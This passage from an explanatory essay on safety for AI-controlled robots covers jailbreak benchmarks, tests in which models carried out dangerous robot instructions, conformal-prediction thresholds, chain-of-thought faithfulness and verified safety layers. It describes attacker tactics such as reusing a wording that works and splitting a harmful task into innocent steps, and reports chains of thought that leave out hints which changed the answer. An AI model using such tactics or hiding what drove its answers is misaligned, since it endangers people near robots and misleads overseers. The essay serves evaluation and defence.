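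If a score of 93.0% means that the model overlooks one person in 14, it is far too low for the only barrier between a robot arm and a child. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature that stops a robot near people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Timing errors also matter. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 locates key events in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, which is long enough for a cup to overflow or tip into someone's lap.

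ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed on 10 November 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2.5. A *jailbreak* is an instruction worded to make an AI system do something it is supposed to refuse. The dataset contains disguised unsafe requests to a robot and is open to other researchers. In the tests, Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon supervised the robot's decisions.

Press reports disagree about the results. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) gives Argon a resistance of 99.5%, compared with 82% for ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays an article in Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5% on 1,500 prompts. Neither outlet explains how its percentages were calculated. One pair may describe a model alone and the other a complete system, or they may come from different parts of the dataset, but that is a guess. A resistance of 98.8%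 implies more than twice as many failures as 99.5%, or 18 instead of seven or eight on 1,500 prompts.

Both pairs of figures come from the developer, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified them. The 1,500 prompts share a few dozen scenes, so they are probably not independent trials. If a model fails to detect a hazard in one scene, it may fail on every prompt set there. If the dataset contains only unsafe requests, as the reports suggest, the score measures only misses, and a buyer would need a second test with harmless requests to measure false alarms.

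Infobae also reports that when people were nearby, Gemini Robotics 2.5 completed tasks safely 43% more often than before. Readers can infer little about the remaining risk without the starting rate, because an increase of about 43% could mean a rise from 40% to 57% or from 69% to 99%.

### Tests by outsiders

Researchers outside the large developers have found much higher failure rates. Lindahl (2025) describes a study in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in which a team tested language models for controlling robots in everyday settings, such as helping an older person at home. The team based its harmful requests on research and FBI reports about the use of technology for abuse, and every model failed. Requests based on real abuse make the test more relevant than invented ones would, but the models date from 2025 or earlier.

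Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots in physical conditions, produced the figures that newspapers quote most often. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold in 27% of the company's trials, and in 88% when the testers deliberately blurred the camera images. Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد* gives the same percentages but describes them as the share of trials in which robots could be persuaded to do dangerous tasks. These claims differ, because a robot could exceed a risk threshold through clumsiness alone.

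The press accounts leave out how many trials Robocurve ran, how it set the threshold and which models the percentages cover. Mehr News names only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which refused to harm a doll but carried out two other hazardous instructions. The percentages therefore can't serve as a failure rate for any particular robot. But if Robocurve changed nothing else, the jump from 27% to 88% still suggests how strongly a result can depend on the quality of the camera image.

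Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* gives more detail about the method of RoboHarm, an evaluation with similar tasks. It reports that the researchers gave three AI systems control of the same pair of robot arms and five dangerous instructions. One instruction targeted a doll that stood in for a baby, and the others would have created hazards such as a fire or an electric shock. Each system received each instruction 20 times, for a total of 300 trials, and human reviewers classified the outcomes.

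Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 of its 100 trials on safety grounds and completed the dangerous action in 34. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused two and completed 60. MolmoAct2, a VLA model from the research institute Ai2, completed six, but it cannot refuse in words, so its inaction may have been incompetence. According to ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*, all 20 of Fable's safety refusals concerned the doll, and it refused at most one of the other 80 trials. The doll clearly stood in for a child, while recognizing the danger in the other scenes required knowing what happens when two harmless-looking things come together.

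Fable made no errors in its 20 trials with the doll, but by the exact form of the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 14%. All 20 trials used the same wording and scene, so this limit applies only to repetitions of that one instruction. The evaluation's 300 trials cover only five situations, and repeating them would not test any others.

### Choosing a threshold by conformal prediction

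These tests measure how often a finished system fails. In *conformal prediction*, a statistical method, a designer instead chooses an acceptable miss rate first and then sets the filter's threshold to achieve it. The method works with any model that produces a score, however large or opaque.

Suppose a filter gives every planned action a risk score and blocks those at or above a threshold. The designer collects 99 cases that people have labelled unsafe and that weren't in the training data. She runs the filter on them and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If the five lowest scores are 0.12, 0.19, 0.23, 0.31 and 0.34, the threshold is 0.34.

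If a new unsafe case resembles the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are sorted by score. The filter misses it only if its score is below 0.34, which would put it among the five lowest of the 100. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 5%.

Setting the threshold at the k-th lowest score among n unsafe cases limits the chance of a miss to k/(n + 1). Since k is at least 1, a bound of one in a thousand needs at least 999 unsafe cases, and a bound of one in a million needs at least 999,999, which few hospitals could collect.

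The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the designer might have collected. An unlucky set could contain too few of the hard cases and leave the threshold too high. For about one set in 20, the filter's actual miss rate would be above 9%. The designer needs more cases to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below a limit than to keep the average below it. If the threshold is set at the lowest score, the filter misses none of the collected cases and the rule of three applies again, so a limit of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million cases.

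The method controls misses but not false alarms. If a filter gave every action a random score between 0 and 1, the fifth-lowest of 99 scores would be about 0.05. With that threshold, the filter would block about 95% of unsafe actions, as promised, but also about 95% of safe ones. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's governor, which missed 32.6% of unacceptable texts, could meet the same 5% bound, but probably only with a threshold so low that it blocked most of the arm's work. Conformal prediction exposes a poor model's weakness as false alarms but can't improve the model.

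### Robots that ask for help

Luo and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances Using Conformal Prediction*. They tuned warning systems, including one for drivers and one for a robot's grip, so that the share of unsafe situations that triggered no warning stayed below a chosen limit.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the table has a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on it. A language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every option above a threshold, which the designers set beforehand using scenes where they knew the right step. It acts if only one option remains and asks the person if several do.

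The threshold ensures that the remaining options include the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. As long as the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the step, the task succeeds at least that often. A better model leaves fewer options, so the robot asks fewer questions.

Asking a person is an attractive alternative to risking a miss or a false alarm. If the robot can't tell whether the cocoa is hot, it can say so to the nurse. But KnowNo treats the step the user wants as the "right" one, so when the user wants something harmful, the method would help the robot do it more reliably. An ethical filter would have to use labels for what is acceptable instead of what the user wants.

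Later work has applied the method to other decisions. *Explore until Confident* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) uses it to decide when a robot has seen enough of a building to answer a question about it. A ward robot could likewise move its camera to look under the lid before interrupting the nurse. *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLA model's internal activity to predict whether the task is about to fail, and conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. However, it detects task failures, which do not include smoothly delivering near-boiling cocoa.

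### When new cases don't resemble the old ones

All these bounds assume *exchangeability*, which the calculation does not check. Exchangeability means that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely, as with cards in a shuffled pack.

*Distribution shift* breaks the assumption without anyone intending it. Suppose a designer calibrates a filter on open cups and the ward then buys some with lids. If the lidded cups account for 10% of the unsafe cases and the filter misses 60% of them, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%, more than double the 5% bound. A dirty lens could raise the miss rate even more, judging by Robocurve's result with blurred images. If engineers know how the mixture of cases has changed, they can reweight the old cases to recover a valid bound, unless the new mixture includes a type of case that is missing from the old data.

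A change in the robot can cause a shift too. In RoboHarm, Fable and Astra completed the dangerous toaster task in only six and seven of their 20 trials, and ČT24 explains that in the rest the robot tried and failed. A tester who counted only completed harms would get a reassuring figure that would no longer hold for a robot with a more dexterous arm.

People who want the robot to misbehave look for the cases that the filter gets wrong. On the less favourable of the two ASIMOV-Jailbreak figures, 1.2% of disguised requests succeed, so someone who tried 100 unrelated requests would have a 70% chance of at least one success. On the more favourable figure of 0.5%, the chance would still be 39%. Real attackers can do better by learning from each refusal, and once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it, so the miss rate for that wording is close to 100% whatever the benchmark average.

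An attacker can also split a harmful task into innocent steps. Mehr News reports that Google trained its robots to resist small, apparently harmless instructions that gradually lead to danger. A bound on single instructions doesn't cover such a sequence, so testers would need to collect and label whole sequences, and there are vastly more of those than single instructions. Publishing a dataset of attacks helps other researchers check the results, but it also lets developers train on the same prompts. Later scores may then overstate how well a robot resists new attacks.

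Disputed labels affect what the bound covers. A 5% miss rate means the filter misses 5% of the cases that a particular group of people would call unsafe. For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues discarded text scenarios on which their raters had low agreement. They required at least 60% agreement for the videos, so two of the five raters may have disagreed with the other three about a clip that was kept. As with ETHICS, cases like the discarded ones will still arise when a filter is in use, and the bound doesn't apply to them.

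The raters may also agree and be wrong. Suppose one in ten of the remarks that humiliate patients seems harmless to everyone on the panel. Those remarks are labelled "acceptable", so they never enter the set of unsafe cases that the designer uses to set the threshold. If the filter learns to let them all through, the true miss rate will be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%, while the official figure stays at 5%. A million more cases from the same panel would lower the official figure but would not change how the filter treats the remarks that the panel overlooked.

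## Can anyone read a learned filter's reasons?

Testing finds a mistake only when the filter's verdict conflicts with a label someone has assigned. A person who could read the filter's reasons might find others. If the filter permits a humiliating remark because it contains no swear words, a nurse who reads that reason can see that it is a bad one, even if every rater approved the remark. Reasons would also help a hospital tell a sound verdict from one that is correct only by luck, such as a verdict based on red mugs.

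Some users need these reasons sooner than others. A supervisor or a second program that checks a verdict before the robot acts on it needs the reason within about a second. A nurse who wants to contest a blocked drink can wait a minute, and an investigator who wants to know why the filter permitted a scalding drink can wait weeks.

### Why a risk score is not a reason

Suppose Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's governor stops the robot and displays a risk score of 0.59. By their formula, the language model rated the instruction about 85–90% likely to be unsafe. Either "Cut the bread beside Mia" or "Pull the blanket off the man in bed four" could produce that score. A nurse who knows that the bread knife is plastic can only accept or reject the total, because the score has no entry for the knife that she could correct.

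A reason would have to name something the verdict depended on, such as the sharpness of the knife. The nurse could then check whether the knife is sharp, and an engineer could check whether the verdict changes when it isn't. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds right.

### Which inputs mattered?

*Feature attribution* methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. One of the best known, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, for example with some words deleted, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The sum's weights serve as the explanation.

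SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a filter's risk score is 0.1 for a scene with neither steam nor a child, 0.2 with only the child, 0.3 with only the steam, and 0.9 with both. Adding the child raises the score by 0.1 if the scene is empty and by 0.6 if it already has steam. SHAP averages these and credits the child with 0.35. The steam gets 0.45 by the same method. The credits add up to 0.8, which is the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. This property is called completeness.

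The nurse can't tell from these numbers how the filter would treat another case. A second filter that simply added 0.35 for a child and 0.45 for steam would have the same explanation. With a threshold of 0.4, the second filter would block a steaming drink for an adult (0.55), while the first would permit it (0.3).

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorems cover methods, such as SHAP, that are complete and linear, where linear means that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. For neural networks and other flexible models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how the model behaves, for example whether it relies on an irrelevant feature. The researchers recommend that users first decide exactly what they want to know and then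 run the model repeatedly to find out. In the example of the adult's drink, an engineer can run the filter on a scene with an adult in it.

A dishonest supplier could also exploit attribution methods. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered inputs, where it may behave differently than on real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided by race alone, yet both methods attributed the decisions to innocuous features. One classifier used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida.

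For images, attribution usually produces a *saliency map*, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a convincing map, such as one that highlights Mia's hand and the steam, may not explain the network's output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Plain gradients and another method, GradCAM, passed the test.

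*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and were designed so that researchers knew which object determined the label. A hospital would therefore need to repeat such checks on its own filter and scenes. Even then, a pass would show only that the map depends on the network. A map that covers the mug would not show whether the filter responded to the heat or the colour.

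An input to a robot can barely affect its next movement and still determine how the task ends. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) describes a method that ranks parts of a VLA model's input by their effect on the whole task. The researchers tested the ranking by replacing the top-ranked parts, rerunning the robot from the same starting point and measuring the drop in success. Their method identified critical information better than one that looked only at the immediate action. Such tests require restarting the same scene repeatedly, which is possible in a simulator but not on a hospital ward.

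Explanation methods vary widely in speed. In the business-research study *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a LIME explanation took about 0.1 seconds and a SHAP explanation about 30 seconds on a large server. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports an average of 22 minutes for SHAP on a language model that predicted court decisions. A 22-minute wait is acceptable after an accident but too slow to help before a handover. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) adds that a robot makes hundreds of linked decisions per second, so explaining each one separately misses what connects them.

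### The model's own written reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning in a *chain of thought* before it gives a verdict. A nurse can read it without technical training. But the text is another output of the network, and the verdict may depend on something the text omits.

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought omits something that influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that a 2025 evaluation of this kind found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

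Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Across all models, the rate for hints about the user's opinion was only 53.9%. If a nurse on the ward told the robot, "I'm sure that's cool enough," the filter might switch from "block" to "permit" while its written reasoning discussed only the size of the cup.

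These rates are rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, although the final answers may just be shorter. Either way, a hospital that keeps only the final message would lose much of the evidence.

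A reasonable defence of chains of thought is that they tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer, according to work summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A filter may need to write down intermediate steps when it compares a list of ingredients with a patient's allergies, but it probably doesn't when it sees steam beside a toddler. According to the same summary, models often keep writing after they have reached an answer. Even an unfaithful chain of thought can be useful as a warning if it tends to look different when the model is about to do something harmful.

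Researchers can check whether a robot's written reasoning affects its movement. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models that write their reasoning and then produce a path for a car. They rewrote the decision in a model's text, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording can change a network's output, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They also checked whether the path ended on the side stated in the original text.

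The table gives results for three of the models. Each effect is a share of how much blanking the cameras changed the path.

| Model and test set | Paths ending on the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 8% | 19% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% | 7% |
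| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but changing the decision in the text moves the path less than half as far as deleting the text. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, which may determine both the text and the path. Someone who checked only whether the text and path agreed would wrongly conclude that the text explains the driving.

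The Alpamayo models respond more to changes in the decision, but their text predicted whether their paths would go left or right only about as well as a coin toss. This comparison may be somewhat unfair, since a car that nudges left around a truck on a road that bends right could still end up on the right. Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase objects that the text had named. The new text no longer mentioned those objects, but the path did not always follow the new text.

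Even correct reasoning may not improve behaviour. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict from a partly written chain of thought whether the finished version would be correct, and to favour better words when that seemed unlikely. With Alpamayo-1.5, the share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions fell by 30.4% on difficult simulated drives. With DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, correct statements about whether the arm was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the number of tasks the arm completed barely increased.

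*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found a much stronger effect in DeepThinkVLA. When the researchers corrupted an instruction, the arm's success rate fell, and supplying the reasoning from the correct instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points. In those tasks, only language could identify the goal. Karnik and colleagues summarise the work as finding that the model's actions depend on object names in the text but not on spatial terms or the order of the steps. The two results are therefore compatible. They also suggest a risk for filters that use such a model, since the word "cocoa" might direct the arm while "wait until it cools" has no effect.

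A second program can at least compare the text with the movement as the robot operates. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether a car's path performs the manoeuvre in its text, and tests it on 150 human-annotated pairs. A similar monitor could stop a robot that wrote "leave the cup on the counter" and then reached for Mia's bed. But a match between text and movement would not establish that the text caused the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) warns that models judged only on such agreement may produce plausible explanations loosely connected to how they choose actions.

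Written reasoning also takes time. Karnik and colleagues' method took about 2.3 seconds per step for driving and 4.4 seconds for the arm. A car at 50 km/h travels 32 metres in 2.3 seconds. *Trust Through Transparency* (2025) measured 6 to 51 seconds for explanations of a mobile robot's navigation, though on a very small computer. Designers can save time by letting the robot act before the text is finished, but in the tests in *Fast ECoT* (2025) this generally made the reasoning less faithful to the action.

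### Looking inside the network

In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to identify the internal computations that produce a network's output. As the network processes an input, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as the content of an instruction, from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

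Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave VLA models several kinds of instruction, including prohibitions of the form "do not" followed by the task. Probes on the models' late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet the VLA model π0.5 completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials when told not to do it, compared with 86.7% when asked to do it. An investigator who looked only at the probe might conclude that the robot had taken the prohibition into account.

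To find out what information a network uses, researchers change its activations and observe the result. In *activation patching*, they run the network on a correct instruction and a corrupted one, then copy one layer's activations from the first run into the second. If this restores the first run's output, that layer carries information the network needs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) used this technique on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, another VLA model. Both models responded strongly when the instruction was empty or its directions were reversed, but much less when it named an object that wasn't there. If a ward filter had the same weakness, replacing "water" with "bleach" in an instruction might barely change its verdict.

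Grant and colleagues copied activations from a whole task into a simulated robot that was looking at a different scene. The robot followed the old task's path in 99.6% of episodes with π0.5, but only about half the time with two other models. They then repeated the experiment on a physical arm, after moving the object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, sometimes closing its gripper on empty air. The copied activations evidently encoded a place rather than the idea of picking up that object. Without them, the arm went to the object's new position, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot normally ignores its cameras.

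Researchers also want a readable list of what the activations represent. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and hope that each feature has one meaning. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of these networks and identified 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space. But removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations they tried, probably because several features carry the same concept.

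A rewritten version of a model's activations can also look accurate and omit something essential. One type of autoencoder averaged the activations of π0.5 over the 50 steps of a planned movement. It reproduced over 95% of their variation, but when the researchers put its output back into the model, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object and having finished with it, so an engineer could not have relied on the autoencoder's output to explain the robot's behaviour.

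These studies examined models that move robots, and none examined a model that judges whether a movement is acceptable. Only a few years ago, there was little research of this kind on robots. Probes are promising for use during operation because each takes only a small extra calculation. Patching is better suited to an investigation because it requires additional runs of the network for every layer and position of interest. Wulff and Cangelosi report that a quicker approximation closely matched patching for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5.

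### Should a hospital refuse to use opaque models?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She points out that a separate explanation cannot match a model in every case, since it would then be the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader doesn't know which cases it gets wrong.

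Rudin argues that using a readable model often doesn't reduce accuracy much when the inputs are meaningful quantities. One of her examples is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used. The hot drink on Mia's ward is a similar case, since temperature and age are meaningful quantities too.

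The usual reply is that images and language are different, because nobody can write a readable formula for a frightened face. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* notes that researchers have extracted readable programs from neural controllers, but that doing so typically sacrifices the performance that made the networks attractive. For images, Rudin's answer includes networks that explain a verdict by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. A nurse could see that such a filter had matched a patient's raised shoulders to those of a frightened patient in a training picture, but not why it rated them as similar.

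Developers are now trying to extend the approach to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions. An explanation must correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model's inputs or internal state, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. The second condition addresses the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited, because a model can behave unpredictably on artificial inputs it never saw in training. Another option is to learn explicit rules instead of a network.

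Critics also question why machines should be held to a higher standard of explanation than people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when asked. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that demanding much more transparency from algorithms than from people is a double standard.

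That is a good argument against requiring a complete account of every computation, but it is not a reason to trust a filter's written explanation. If anything, the explanation deserves the same suspicion as the shoppers' answers. The same filter on 50 robots also repeats its mistake on all of them, while a nurse's bad habit affects only her own patients.

Rudin's case for readable models is weaker for recognising fear, where a hospital may have to choose between an opaque model and a less accurate readable one. If the readable model misses twice as many frightened patients, the robot will lift more patients against their wishes, and being able to read the model's reasoning won't help them.

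### Explanations with a proof

Some explanations avoid Rudin's objection because they come with a proof that they match the model. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) describes a method for finding them. Each explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the verdict whatever the other inputs are, with no unnecessary values. The method starts with all the inputs fixed and tries to free each one in turn. If a verifier proves that the verdict can't change, the input stays free. Otherwise, the method fixes it again.

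Suppose the imaginary drinks filter blocks a drink at 70 °C for a three-year-old. The engineer lets the age vary, tests all 18 possible ages and finds that the filter blocks the drink every time. She then lets the temperature vary too and finds that the filter permits some drinks. The proven reason is therefore "the drink is at 70 °C", and the child's age was irrelevant. The hospital also learns that the filter is stricter than the hospital's rule, which concerned only children under five.

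The method's running time rises quickly with the size of the input. A photograph with 150,528 values would need one proof for each value. At 100 seconds per proof, the time limit for the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition, that would take about 174 days. Treating the picture as 196 square patches would reduce this to about five and a half hours. But each free patch could then contain any pattern, which is a far larger change than those in the competition. Many of the proofs would therefore probably fail, and the explanation would include patches that don't matter.

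For a filter with only a few inputs, an engineer could calculate all the explanations in advance and store them on the robot, which could then display one immediately. For a camera-based filter, even a successful proof would give the nurse only a list of image patches that together guarantee the verdict "calm", without showing what the network had detected in them.

### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) make the more modest proposal that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which is the "black box" of the title. It would continuously store what the sensors detected and relevant information about the robot's internal state. For a learned filter, a useful record would include the instruction, camera images, proposed action, score, threshold and verdict, all timestamped.

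After a scald, such a record could show that the filter had received a clear picture of the steam and permitted the handover, or that a nurse had lowered the threshold an hour earlier. Either fact could settle who was responsible for a particular step. The record would also include the score of 0.31 that led the filter to permit the handover, but not the reason the score wasn't higher.

The recorder still helps with explanation because it lets investigators use the slow methods. If the developer has kept the exact version of the model, an investigator can rerun it on the recorded images. She can erase the steam, change the colour of the mug or patch one layer at a time, and take as many weeks as she needs. If the model uses randomness, the recorder must also store the random seed, or the second run may give a different verdict.

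Recording the images also creates problems. Ten uncompressed images per second at the size above, with one byte per value, add up to about 130 gigabytes a day, and they would show patients being washed and dressed. A hospital could keep only the minutes around each intervention, but a filter that wrongly permits a drink doesn't intervene, so those minutes would be missing. And if the supplier has replaced the model since the accident and deleted the old one, the investigator can't test the images of the steaming cup on the filter that was running at the time.

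## Does a verified safety layer restore the guarantee?

A designer who can't prove much about a large model or read its reasoning can leave the model unchanged and put a safety layer between it and the motors. This layer is meant to keep the robot within a set of safe states. It is often a short formula, so engineers can prove that it works whatever commands the model sends. But the formula needs the positions of people and objects, and on most robots another learned model supplies them.

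### Control barrier functions in one dimension

Many safety layers use a *control barrier function*, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set. Suppose a robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still. The distance between them is x, and the robot must never come closer than d. A suitable function is:

h = x − d

The robot is safe as long as h is not negative. Braking only when h reaches zero would be too late, so the layer limits how quickly h may fall. It requires the rate of change of h to be at least −a × h, where a is a positive number that the designer chooses. Since h falls at the robot's approach speed v, the requirement becomes:

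v ≤ a(x − d)

With a = 2 per second, x = 0.8 m and d = 0.5 m, the limit is 0.6 m/s. The layer leaves a controller command of 0.4 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 1 m/s to 0.6 m/s.

The limit falls as the robot gets closer to the line. Even a robot that always drives at the limit never crosses the line, because h shrinks by the same proportion every second and so never reaches zero. Here h starts at 30 cm and is about 4 cm after one second and about half a centimetre after two. The proof also works for a computer that sets the speed only 20 times a second, because h can fall by at most 10% of its value between updates and so stays positive.

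If a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, h falls at v + 1 m/s, so the limit on v becomes 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 m/s and the robot must back away at 0.4 m/s or faster. If there is a wall behind the robot, no available command meets this requirement and the proof no longer applies.

A robot arm has several joints and moves in three dimensions, so its safety layer solves a small optimisation problem many times a second. The solution is the command closest to the controller's that still meets the requirement.

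If the perception software misclassifies the person as furniture and sets d to 0.1 m, the limit becomes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 m/s. A robot driving at that limit crosses the 0.5 m line about 0.3 seconds later, still moving at 0.8 m/s. The proof still holds, but it applies to the wrong safe set, so it guarantees only that the robot stays at least 10 cm from the person.

### AEGIS

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a safety layer for robot arms controlled by a VLA model. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and outputs text, is given the robot's instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton". A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn the region into a cloud of points in space. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the points. Another ellipsoid encloses the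 gripper, and the barrier function measures the gap between the two. The calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle, but their theorem assumes "accurate safety assessment", precise filtering of the point cloud, and ellipsoids that fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. It therefore also assumes that the vision-language model has named the right object. To remove noise, the program discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre. If some of those points belonged to the handle of a pan, the ellipsoid might not enclose the handle, and the assumption of full enclosure would fail.

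The researchers tested AEGIS in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built by placing everyday objects near an arm's target or in its path. It has 32 scenarios with 50 episodes each. AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% when the arm could move but not rotate its gripper, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could do both. It also raised task completion from 50.9% to 68.1% without rotation and from 57.8% to 67.5% with it, partly because an arm that knocks over a carton may then be unable to reach its target.

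Despite the theorem, the arm still collided with something in 22% to 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to perception errors. The vision-language model named the wrong obstacle, the detector located it inaccurately, or the filtering made it look too small. AEGIS also protects only the gripper, so other parts of the arm sometimes hit things. In one episode they plotted, h stayed positive throughout, which they take as confirmation that the layer works. But the program calculates h from the estimated ellipsoids, so h could stay positive even while the gripper pushed over a carton that lay partly outside its ellipsoid.

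Perception errors probably explain only some of the collisions. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) extended AEGIS to protect the wrist and forearm as well, which reduced collisions on SafeLIBERO from 31.31% of episodes to 25.19%. When they used each obstacle's exact shape and position instead of camera-based estimates, the rates were still 21.94% without the wider protection and 14.44% with it. The benchmark counts a collision whenever an obstacle moves by about a millimetre, even if another object pushed it, so some of these were trivial. However, in the camera-based tests with wider protection, the median displacement in collisions was 32.5 mm. The elbow and upper arm had no protection, and the filter only approximated how the arm's links would move.

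### Whole arms and moving obstacles

AEGIS guards against one object at a time. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses depth sensors to map all the occupied space around the arm, then solves Poisson's equation for the free space. The solution is zero at every surface and positive everywhere else in the free space, so it can serve as a barrier function. The filter covers the whole arm and any object in the gripper.

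On SafeLIBERO, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. AEGIS reached 73.0%, even though they gave it the correct name of the obstacle each time, which again suggests that misidentification causes only some of its collisions. But the arm completed fewer tasks with their filter than with AEGIS (55.5% against 68.1%), and the share of tasks completed without a collision was about the same (52.1% against 54.4%).

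The guarantee holds only if the map never understates the size of an obstacle. The filter cannot protect an object the sensors miss, and a held object that slips in the gripper may stick out beyond the shape the filter assumes. A fast obstacle could also require the arm to exceed its maximum speed. In a demonstration on a physical arm, the robot twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way.

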